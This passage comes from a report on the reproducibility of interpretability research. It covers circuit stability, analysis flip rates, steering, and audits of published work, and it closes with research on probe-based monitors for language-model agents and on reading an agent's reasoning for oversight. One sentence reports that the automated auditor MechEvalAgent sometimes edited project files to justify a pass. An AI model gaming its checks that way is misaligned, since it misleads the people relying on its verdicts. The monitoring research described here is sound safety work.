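To measure the effect, the team used the *bootstrap*. They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, so that some examples appeared several times and others not at all. They searched for a circuit with each dataset and compared the resulting circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each that share 72 have a Jaccard index of 72/128, or 0.56.

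The team studied three language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They also tried new datasets from the same source and, for two of the tasks, paraphrased prompts.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Shared connections if each circuit had 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 72 |
| New dataset from the same source | 0.790 | 88 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89 |

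New datasets gave more stable circuits than resampled ones, which is odd because, for a simple average, new samples of the same size should vary about as much as bootstrap samples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts than to sampling noise, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. Some of it may come from how they built the datasets.

Changing the method had larger effects on some tasks. In one version of Llama, the team tried seven combinations of settings on a task about choosing a later year. One combination produced a circuit of 28 connections and another produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so neither was clearly more accurate. The difference in size explains part of the low index, which would have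 been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one.

On a task that required identifying a person in a sentence, the overlap between circuits fell as low as 0.071, but those circuits gave a different answer from the model on about 70% of inputs. This instability is less worrying because a careful researcher would reject such poor explanations anyway. On subject–verb agreement, every circuit had a Jaccard index of at least 0.53 with a reference circuit.

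The team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its Jaccard index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also distinguish instability from non-identifiability, because more data or better estimates might reduce instability but not non-identifiability.

When the network is an agent, the bootstrap needs to resample whole episodes instead of individual steps. Successive steps of an episode look nearly alike, so resampling them individually would make a circuit seem more stable than it is. Resampling episodes would still cover only the situations that the agent's policy reaches.

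### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Changing one setting at a time may understate how much two analysts could disagree. Mahale tested combinations of seven choices, including how to score the connections, what to put in place of removed activations, which metric to use and where to set the threshold. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. Mahale ran all of the analyses on GPT-2 small with one task, completing passages such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a book to" with the right name.

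The plan contained 18,480 analysis specifications. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the rest nothing met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate it and how large it is.

The *flip rate* is the probability that two specifications chosen at random lead to different claims. If *N* specifications produce a claim and *n*_c of them produce claim *c*, it is

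*F* = 1 − Σ *n*_c(*n*_c − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

Suppose ten analysts study the grid agent. Five place its goal detector in the early layers, three in the late layers and two in the middle. Of the 90 ordered pairs of analysts, 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 agree and the other 62 disagree, so the flip rate is 62/90, or 69%.

In Mahale's experiment, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, that the circuit is widely distributed and dominated by early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications. The second most common, that the circuit is sparse and dominated by late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale regards these as contradictory accounts of the same behaviour. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was only 0.04.

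Much of this disagreement comes from size. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a circuit of 10 lay entirely inside one of 10,000, their Jaccard index would be 0.001, and nearly a fifth of all pairs combined those two sizes. The two leading claims could also both be true in a sense, if the few strongest connections are late and most of the weaker ones are early. Mahale therefore recalculated the flip rate with various choices held fixed:

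| What stayed fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| Size of the circuit, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

The last figure is the best evidence that analysts would disagree about where the behaviour is located, as well as about how much of the network to include. It combines results that differed sharply by circuit size. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim, while at each size from 10 to 2,000 connections the flip rate was between 34% and 58%.

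A comparison with random circuits also depended on size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for real circuits and 42.3% for random ones, so the search methods do find something about the network, even though their results vary. Overall, random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7% and looked more stable than real ones, because a large random circuit touches every part of the network and always leads to the same claim.

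One weakness is that a reasonable specification can produce an unreasonable circuit. The smallest circuits got only about 51% of the examples right by themselves. Analysts who required a circuit to reproduce the behaviour would discard many of these, and the experiment doesn't give the flip rate among the circuits they would keep.

Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding when a claim is stable enough to include in the technical documentation that the law requires for some AI systems. An analyst first lists all the defensible specifications and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. The claim is *filable* at tolerance α if at least a 1 − α share of the specifications support the most common claim. With a tolerance of 20%, eight of the ten analysts of the grid agent would have to agree, so a claim with five supporters would fail. The claims about GPT-2 small also failed, with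 a share of 41.1%. Even a much vaguer claim with only two possible values reached 72.9%.

The rule shows where methods disagree without requiring a regulator to choose the correct one. But a company could pass by listing only specifications that agree, and every method could agree on a claim that is wrong. The rule works best as a check on stability, alongside separate tests of whether the explanation predicts the network's behaviour.

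Mahale's experiment has little bearing on retraining, because the seeds selected the prompts and every analysis used the same weights. The experiment also covers only one model and one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on a second language model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

In the Sokoban agent's network, manual inspection and an automated method both identified channels that store box pushes but gave different counts. Two analyses are far too few to estimate how often changing the method changes a conclusion, but they suggest that it can alter the details of a finding without altering the general result.

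### Two ways to get a more stable result

Some researchers have tried to make circuits more stable. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) search for a circuit many times, each time deleting a random part of the dataset, and classify each component by how many runs include it. For example, if they ran 1,000 searches and required 95% agreement, they would include a component that appeared in 995 runs and exclude one that appeared in 5. A component that appeared in 600 would be too uncertain to classify, so the final circuit would also omit it.

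The method comes with a guarantee. If each run deletes an example with probability *p* and the required agreement is τ, then with high confidence the decisions on the classified components will stay the same after up to

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋

additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset. For images, the team used *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives *r* = 1. The guarantee therefore covers a change to one of the 50 images that define each class. On one language task, *p* = 0.99 gave a guarantee for 59 changes, but each run then saw an average of only one of the 100 prompts.

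To test the procedure's own randomness, the team repeated it with 40 seeds on 100 classes of images. The circuits from different seeds had an average Jaccard index of 0.973, and even for the ten least stable classes it stayed above 0.95. This is much higher than the 0.561 from the language-model bootstrap, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because only the random deletions changed here, not the dataset. Two votes of 1,000 runs each on the same data should give similar results. The seeds also didn't affect the network's training, so the result doesn't apply to retrained networks, and the guarantee doesn't cover a change of metric or search method.

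It is also unclear how well these circuits explain the network. On a set of images chosen to fool classifiers, the full network classified 7% correctly, while the certified circuits classified 94% correctly. Anani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept and leave out misleading cues. But each circuit was built for one class and tested on images of that class, so it could score well by favouring that class. A circuit that explains the full network's behaviour should also reproduce its mistakes.

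A different response is that the exact circuit may not matter if the analysis still gives reliable control over the model. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) look for sparse autoencoder features that are active together on prompts showing an unwanted behaviour, such as toxicity or *sycophancy* (agreeing with whatever the user believes). They average the directions of those features at each layer and use the averages to steer the model away from the behaviour.

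The average of a circuit's feature directions can stay nearly the same when the features change. Suppose one circuit contains features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another contains (1, 0) and (0.1, 1). They share one of three distinct features, so their Jaccard index is 0.33, but the cosine similarity between their averages is above 0.99.

The team found a milder version of this in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, when they redrew the prompts. The Jaccard index for the circuits' connections was 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, while the cosine similarity between the steering directions was 0.90 and 0.97, respectively. The reduction in unwanted behaviour was also nearly the same. These results come from only two draws.

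The directions were less stable when the team changed only the ordinary prompts used for contrast. With unrelated text as the contrast, cosine similarity to the original direction fell to between 0.60 and 0.65 for toxicity and to about 0.34 for sycophancy, and steering with the sycophancy direction no longer had any effect. Even a fresh set of contrast prompts from the same source reduced the similarity for sycophancy to 0.45 and the steering effect from 0.070 to 0.014. The stable directions therefore depend on choosing suitable data.

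A direction that reliably reduces a behaviour can be useful for safety work even though, as with other successful interventions, the components that normally produce the behaviour remain unknown. However, the direction may fail in a new situation.

### Interventions outside the network's normal range

Experiments that change a network's activations have a further problem that repeating them in the same way will not reveal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that these interventions can create activations unlike those the network normally produces. Atrey's team made a similar criticism of saliency methods, which showed agents images that the game could never produce.

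Suppose a layer has two units and its natural activations for one class all lie within a distance of 1 from zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in this range. If a researcher takes the first unit's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1), the patched activation is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from zero and outside the range. The team also measured three common kinds of intervention, and in each the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

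This can be harmless. If later layers ignore the direction in which the activations have moved, the rest of the computation is the same. But the change can also activate a pathway that the network never normally uses. The team constructed a small network to show how. It receives four activations, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and has three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, *h*₂ − 0.5)
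- unit 3 = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The network adds them up and answers A if the total is above zero and B otherwise. Each class has two kinds of input. A common way to change the answer from B to A is to add class A's average activations minus class B's, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
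| A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes the answer to A in both cases. But for the first kind of B, the new answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. The edit's success therefore doesn't show that the network normally uses the added direction to recognise A.

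An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the network adds an input for the context and a third possible answer, C. Without the edit, the network outputs C only once the context value reaches 1. After the edit, it outputs A when the value is below 0.75 and C when it is between 0.75 and 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

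The same concern applies to some of the evidence on agents. Mini and colleagues drew the maze agent towards chosen squares by setting a single activation to a high value, and Bush and colleagues needed vectors four times as large to steer some of their Sokoban networks. These experiments show that the edits can control the agents, but they are weaker evidence about how the agents normally choose a route, unless the edited activations resemble ones that occur in ordinary play. Comparing an edit with random vectors of the same size helps to rule out general disruption, but it doesn't rule out a normally unused pathway that responds specifically to the edit's direction.

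Grant and colleagues tested adding a penalty when training interventions, to keep the edited activations close to natural ones that represent the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the activations more natural without making the intervention less accurate. In a small artificial task, training with only a version of this penalty also produced interventions that transferred better to new classes. They warn that staying closer to natural activations reduces the risk of using a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it, and they have no general method for telling harmful changes from harmless ones. They also suggest checking which units become active after an edit, which would have revealed the role of unit 3 in the small network.

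## Audits that rerun published interpretability work

An outside team needs a published study's code, settings and data to rerun it, and often has to guess at some of them. One of the audits in this section covers a method for explaining agents, and the others cover language models and small networks that learn mathematics. Together they show how reproducible interpretability research is, but not how often findings about agents fail to reproduce.

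### Tracing a decision back to training data

In 2023, Deshmukh and colleagues proposed explaining an agent's action by the experience it had learned from. Their method applies to *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded play. Each recording, or *trajectory*, lists the observations, actions and rewards at each step. A network converts every trajectory into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups trajectories with similar lists. The researchers then train one new agent per cluster, on all the data except that cluster. If a new agent acts differently from the original agent in some situation, the missing cluster is a candidate explanation for the original action. If there are several candidates, the researchers choose the one whose removal changes the data least.

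Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tested four claims from *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*. The original team sent them code for a 7-by-7 grid world but not for the Atari game Seaquest or the HalfCheetah runner, so they wrote those experiments from scratch. They also added two more Atari games.

| Claim | Grid world | Seaquest | HalfCheetah | Breakout | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
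| Removing a cluster never raises the agent's estimate of its return | Supported | Supported | Not supported | Supported | Not supported |
| Trajectories in a cluster share a recognisable behaviour | Supported | Not supported | Not supported | Unclear | Unclear |
| Distant trajectories can influence a decision | Supported | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| People can pick out the trajectories behind a decision | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

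Three of the four claims held in the grid world, the only environment for which Abdel Sadek's team had the original code. The failures in the other environments are weak evidence against the method. The original paper omitted many settings and didn't define the "saturation" point at which training ended. The team used library defaults and trained its Seaquest and HalfCheetah agents for only ten rounds of 100 steps. Its version of Seaquest also allowed more actions than the original. In HalfCheetah, seven of the ten agents trained without one cluster of data estimated a higher return than the agent trained on all the data, but these estimates may be unreliable after so little training.

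The successes also need some qualification, because a new agent may act differently due to chance in training rather than the missing data. In the grid world, removing any of six clusters changed the agent's action in a smaller share of squares than the standard deviation across five seeds. Retraining several agents on the full data would show how many changes to expect from chance alone.

To test the claim about distant trajectories, the team measured how far each decision was from the trajectories that supposedly explained it. On an 11-by-11 board, the average was usually more than six steps. However, unless a trajectory passed through the decision's square, the team averaged the distance over all the trajectory's squares. A 13-square trajectory that starts one step from the decision and moves directly away would have a distance of (1 + 2 + … + 13)/13 = 7. The distance to the nearest square,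 which is one step in this example, would have been a better test.

The team also repeated the original study of human judgement, with 20 people instead of 10. Participants saw four trajectories, two of which came from the cluster the method had chosen. They picked one of those two about 72.5% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. The questions covered only two squares of the grid, and the team concluded that neither study was large enough to support the claim.

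### Thirty projects and an automated auditor

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI system that audits interpretability research. It checks whether a project's plan, code and conclusions agree, runs the code, and tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report. It also tests whether the findings apply to new models or data.

The team tried it on 30 projects, but only ten were human-written repositories from published research. An AI research agent produced the other 20, half of them repeating known results and half exploring open questions. One human-written repository, from Sandmann's team, concerned the Leela chess network. The others mostly concerned language models.

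More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The standard was strict, which makes these figures less alarming. A single failed check counted against a project, and the system had to pass an item in all three of its runs. Human-written repositories passed 78.9% of the checks. A project that faced ten checks and passed each one independently at that rate would still have a 91% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.789¹⁰).

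Many failures also had little to do with whether a finding was true. Checks on the code failed 60% of the time, often because of missing packages, models that would not load or arrays of the wrong size. The AI-generated projects often corrected such errors in the next block of code. One check penalised repeated code, and human reviewers agreed with only 30–40% of the system's verdicts on it. Among the human-written repositories, one had a notebook that would not open because of a missing bracket, and another lacked the code for two reported analyses. Such faults prevent outsiders from checking the results.

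Bai and colleagues describe an AI-generated project that looked for the circuit a language model uses to complete acronyms. The project reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's output scores and the full model's. When MechEvalAgent reran the code, it got 0.72, which is 9% higher and outside the permitted 5%. The project had used an undisclosed subset of the data, the first 20 examples, while MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset. The human reviewer had missed this.

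The circuits from the two analyses overlapped, and the new score was better, so the failure isn't evidence against the circuit. It may also be unsurprising, because if each example supplied one point for the correlation, a result of 0.66 from 20 examples would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85. The fault was in the reporting, and a 5% tolerance is too strict for a sample that small.

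Human reviewers found 87 problems across the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported 51 others. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, one assigned to each project, so nobody outside the team has confirmed the extra 51. There is clearer evidence that running the code helps, since the full system agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of checks, while versions that couldn't run code or could read only the report averaged about 45%. The system also needed supervision, because in early trials it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

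The generalisation checks were lenient because the system had up to three tries to find a suitable new model or dataset, and one successful example was enough. A finding that held for only 30% of new inputs would pass 66% of the time if the three tries were independent (1 − 0.7³).

The checklist also covers whether main results were reported with error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests. They were in six of the ten human-written repositories and in none of the 20 AI-generated projects. For agents, the nearest comparison is the survey by Atrey's team, in which only three of 46 claims based on saliency maps came with a further experiment. Neither count shows how many studies used several training seeds.

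### Testing claims without the paper

Missing files matter less if the auditor designs a new experiment from the claim alone. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can do this in *Mechanist*. They chose 16 recent interpretability papers and gave three AI systems the main claim of each, but no access to the paper or its code. The systems were Mechanist, which they built themselves; Claude Code, a general coding tool; and AI Scientist, an older research system.

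Three human experts graded the experiments. Mechanist scored 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. These scores were about 9–13% higher than Claude Code's and 31–38% higher than AI Scientist's. AI Scientist often ran out of attempts while dealing with missing software or unusual file layouts.

The percentages are grades for the quality of the experiments. A system could get full credit for contradicting the original paper if it gave a plausible reason for the difference, so the scores can't be converted into a replication rate. None of the nine research topics was reinforcement learning.

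Two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, also graded the experiments. They ranked the three systems in the same overall order as the experts, but with smaller gaps. Mechanist came first in all nine topics under expert grading but in only five under AI grading. Wang's team thinks the experts were better at noticing subtle errors in method. If so, AI graders alone would miss some of the faults that an audit is supposed to find. Claude Code also ran on a Claude model, so Claude Opus 5 might overlook the same mistakes that Claude Code did. All the graders used the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria were right.

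Withholding a paper from an AI doesn't guarantee an independent test, because the AI may remember the result from its training. Bai and colleagues suspected this had happened in one of their AI-generated projects, which reported strong support for a well-known circuit even though the circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's performance in the project's own test.

An audit could also fail to confirm a claim because it changed the method. To test one claim about steering a model, Mechanist used the specified technique and tuned the strength of its interventions on separate data. Claude Code substituted another technique and used a fixed strength. If Claude Code had found no effect, its method could have been the reason.

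### Two explanations of one small network

Rerunning the code can't settle a dispute when both sides have repeatable results. One such dispute concerns a small network that learns to combine shuffles of five cards. Shuffling the cards twice always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles and has to identify the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The network isn't an agent, but its task is simple enough for researchers to work out exactly what each side's explanation predicts.

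Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices. A matrix *P*(*a*) can stand for shuffle *a*, and multiplying two matrices then combines their shuffles. Writing *ab* for the combination of *a* and *b*, the network would score each possible answer *c* by

tr(*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*) *P*(*c*)⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With the simplest choice of matrices, this sum is the number of cards that *c* and *ab* put in the same position, so it is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other. The paper used more compact matrices, which lower every score by one. This score, together with another that tracks whether a shuffle consists of an odd or even number of swaps, explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's outputs.

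Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same type of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of odd and even shuffles. In their account, each hidden unit checks whether the combined shuffle moves a particular card to a particular position.

One of their examples checks whether the card in position 5 ends up in position 1. Suppose that the first shuffle moves this card to position *i*, and that the second moves whatever is in position *j* to position 1. The unit receives 2*i* − 6 from the first shuffle and 6 − 2*j* from the second, so its output is

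max(0, 2(*i* − *j*))

If *i* and *j* are both 3, the card reaches position 1 and the output is 0. If *i* is 3 and *j* is 2, it does not reach position 1 and the output is 2. A second unit with the signs reversed covers cases where *i* is smaller than *j*. Units for all 25 pairs of starting and final positions are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

Adding up these checks also counts the cards that *c* and *ab* put in the same position. Both accounts therefore predict similar output scores, so the scores that had supported the first account couldn't distinguish it from the second. Stander's team trained 128 networks on five-card shuffles. In 126 of them, removing the units that didn't fit the card-checking pattern left accuracy unchanged.

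Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had described individual units correctly but had not explained how the units work together. The first account left out how the hidden units could multiply matrices. The second didn't specify which numbers the units should use. Many choices would give 0 for the right shuffles, but some of those would also give nearly 0 for wrong ones. In the combined account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors as a shuffle rearranges cards, and the network needs a unit for every pair of these vectors to give reliable scores.

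Wu's team tested the explanations by trying to turn each one into a guarantee of accuracy. They first built a simplified network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from it. If the simplified network prefers the right answer by 5 points and the real scores can change that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. A good explanation should make this faster than trying every input. They applied the test to 100 networks trained from different random starts:

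| Basis for the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair of shuffles | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Card-checking account | 0% | Not given |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% is an average across networks. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest. In many of the networks at 0%, some units were missing from the set or didn't fit together as the explanation requires. Every network showed the unit-level patterns from both earlier papers, and nearly all got every answer right. All of them would therefore have passed a retraining test that looked only at individual units, including the roughly half for which the fuller explanation didn't hold.

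A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the card-checking account, because the calculation assumed the worst case for everything the account leaves unspecified. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have exposed a wrong explanation, but the original results support the account less than they had seemed to.

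*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites the dispute to argue for shared audit guidelines and calls the first two papers "incomparable" because of their methods. That word is too strong, since both papers cover the same task and the same kind of network, and Wu's team could compare their claims directly.

The combined account also explains some of the variation between seeds. Chughtai and colleagues had found that different networks appeared to use different matrices, and that some matrices were much more common than others of the same size. Wu and colleagues compare two types with matrices of equal size. The type that networks learned more often needs at least 25 units for a complete set, while the other needs at least 100.

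Researchers have had a similar dispute about networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that two rival circuits, the clock and the pizza, carry out the same general algorithm despite low-level differences. A Fields Institute talk abstract, *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, reports equivalent geometry in the hidden layers of hundreds of independently trained networks. A general algorithm may therefore recur much more reliably than the circuit that carries it out.

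## Language-model agents and the safety arguments made about them

Developers increasingly use large language models as agents. The model reads a task, takes an action such as running a command or clicking a link, sees the result and acts again. Many of these models first learn to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning. Findings about them are harder to repeat than findings about Sokoban agents, because a frontier model usually comes from one very expensive training run and outsiders often can't examine its weights. Its successor may also be released before anyone has repeated the first study. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' safety tests, is dated September 1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors ten weeks later, on November 9.

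### Retrained copies are rare

*Pythia* (2023), which introduced a suite of open language models for research, considered training each model with several seeds. It estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing, so each model was trained only once. Frontier models are far larger than any in the suite.

van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, filled part of the gap. They trained nine new copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and released about 7,000 checkpoints. The seed set both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Including the five original models, this gives 50 runs, enough to identify some as outliers. The released checkpoints also make it cheap to ask when a mechanism forms. *Start Making Sense(s)* examined nine seeds of the smallest model at 154 points in training, a total of 1,386 networks.

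If all nine copies of a model have some property, that is good evidence that at least 72% of models trained with the same recipe have it (the 95% lower confidence bound, 0.05^(1/9)). But the Pythia models were trained only to predict text, so they can't show what reinforcement learning adds. Trott also points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because research and commercial interests determine which models exist.

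A paper may also use several seeds only for its analysis, as Bush and colleagues did in their probing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studied how 11 language models represent whether an answer is correct, used three seeds to split the data and sample text, not to retrain the models.

### Three training runs with different answers

Retraining becomes affordable if researchers repeat only the final stage. Mendi and Bent (2026) did this in *Why2Speak* with Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. The model follows a conversation between several people and, at each point, writes out its reasoning before deciding whether to speak or stay silent. If the reasoning affects the decision, people can oversee the agent partly by reading that reasoning.

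To test this, Mendi and Bent recorded the model's decision after its full reasoning. They then cut the reasoning off halfway, or replaced it with neutral text of the same length, and checked whether the decision changed. Before any reinforcement learning, cutting the reasoning short changed 27.7% of decisions and neutral text changed 40.3%. The difference, 0.126, is the *dependence gap*. A positive gap means half of the real reasoning keeps the model closer to its original decisions than neutral text does, so the content of the reasoning has some effect. The comparison with neutral text matters because any disruption of the usual format pushes this model towards speaking almost every time.

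They then trained the model with two rewards, using three seeds for each. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other added a bonus if finishing the reasoning led to a different decision from cutting it short.

| Reward | Gap, seed 1 | Gap, seed 2 | Gap, seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | 0.029 | 0.091 |
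| Correct decisions plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | 0.084 | 0.024 |

Mendi and Bent found each of these gaps statistically significant at the 5% level when they tested it over the evaluation examples. Someone who had trained only seed 3 would have reported strong statistical evidence that the reasoning affects the decisions. With only seed 2, they would have found that decisions were less stable with half of the real reasoning than with filler. Both results could be correct about the individual checkpoints. But the three runs together give a mean gap of 0.029, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.26, so they don't establish whether the training recipe tends to produce a positive gap, a negative one or none.

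The bonus seems to make the gap larger and more consistent, but with three runs on each side, this could easily be chance. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers should compare rewards across training runs rather than across test examples from a single run.

The dependence gap measures behaviour, so its change of sign doesn't show that the internal mechanism changed. Mendi and Bent also trained probes on the activations of the original model and of a policy trained with each reward. In all three models, the probes could barely read the decision before the reasoning began but could read it easily afterwards. That broad pattern may be more robust than the gap, although the comparison doesn't cover each seed separately.

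All six runs also started from the same pretrained weights and trained only a small set of added weights, which took two to three hours per run. The experiment therefore measures chance variation only in the last stage of training, and starting from a different pretrained model might add more. Most research groups could still run a partial retraining test like this one, and here it was enough to overturn what any single run would have suggested.

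### Sparse autoencoders trained again on the same model

Researchers can also test reproducibility with less compute by keeping the language model fixed and retraining only the tool that interprets it, such as a sparse autoencoder. The results matter for safety because developers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts such as deception. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) made an early check and found that training runs were robust to a change of seed, but it compared only two seeds. Later studies matched individual dictionary entries, usually called *features*, across runs and found much less agreement.

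Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Each had about 33,000 features, with one direction for detecting each feature and another for rebuilding the activations from it. An algorithm paired every feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

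By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings, so a single dictionary misses concepts that another would find.

Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. An older design, which penalises the total activation of the features, was more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries with the older design found that more than 90% of features recurred.

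Shared starting weights can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Another team matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed. Some of the match between layers may come from that shared seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For feature *i* in one dictionary, they estimated the probability that it reappears as

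*p̂*ᵢ = *X*ᵢ / 95

where *X*ᵢ is the number of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75. Many features appeared in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none. The average is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the model, the layer, the size of the dictionary and the matching rule all differed, so the two figures are not in conflict.

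Removing some of the stable features harmed the reconstruction of activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

This is reassuring for research on how a model handles ordinary text, but less so for safety. Unstable features were also rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens (words or word fragments) compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A safety-relevant feature may be rare too, and its average effect on predicting text would then be a poor measure of its importance in the few cases where safety is at stake.

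Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different dictionaries occupied much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions didn't match. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose one dictionary has three features with directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

and another has

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔).

The highest cosine similarity between a feature in one dictionary and a feature in the other is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. But each dictionary's three directions span the whole three-dimensional space. The claim that the model uses this region to represent word fragments could therefore hold for both dictionaries, even though the claim that feature 2 means a capital letter could hold for only one.

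A safety team that searches only one dictionary risks wrongly concluding that a concept is missing from the model. If a feature appears in half of all dictionaries, a search of one will miss it half the time, and a search of five independent ones will miss it about 3% of the time. However, training many autoencoders on a single checkpoint only reanalyzes that checkpoint.

### Monitors that stop working when the format changes

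Some proposed safeguards use a probe to monitor an agent and raise an alarm when it is about to do something wrong. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, built such a probe for an agent that navigates live websites and runs on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step, the agent receives a list of the actions available on the page. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% weren't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

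A linear probe could partly predict these errors before the agent had written anything. Given a randomly chosen pair of one invalid and one valid action, it ranked the invalid one as riskier 80% of the time. Steering the model along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invalid actions and disrupted 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of faulty ones would fall from about a third to about a tenth.

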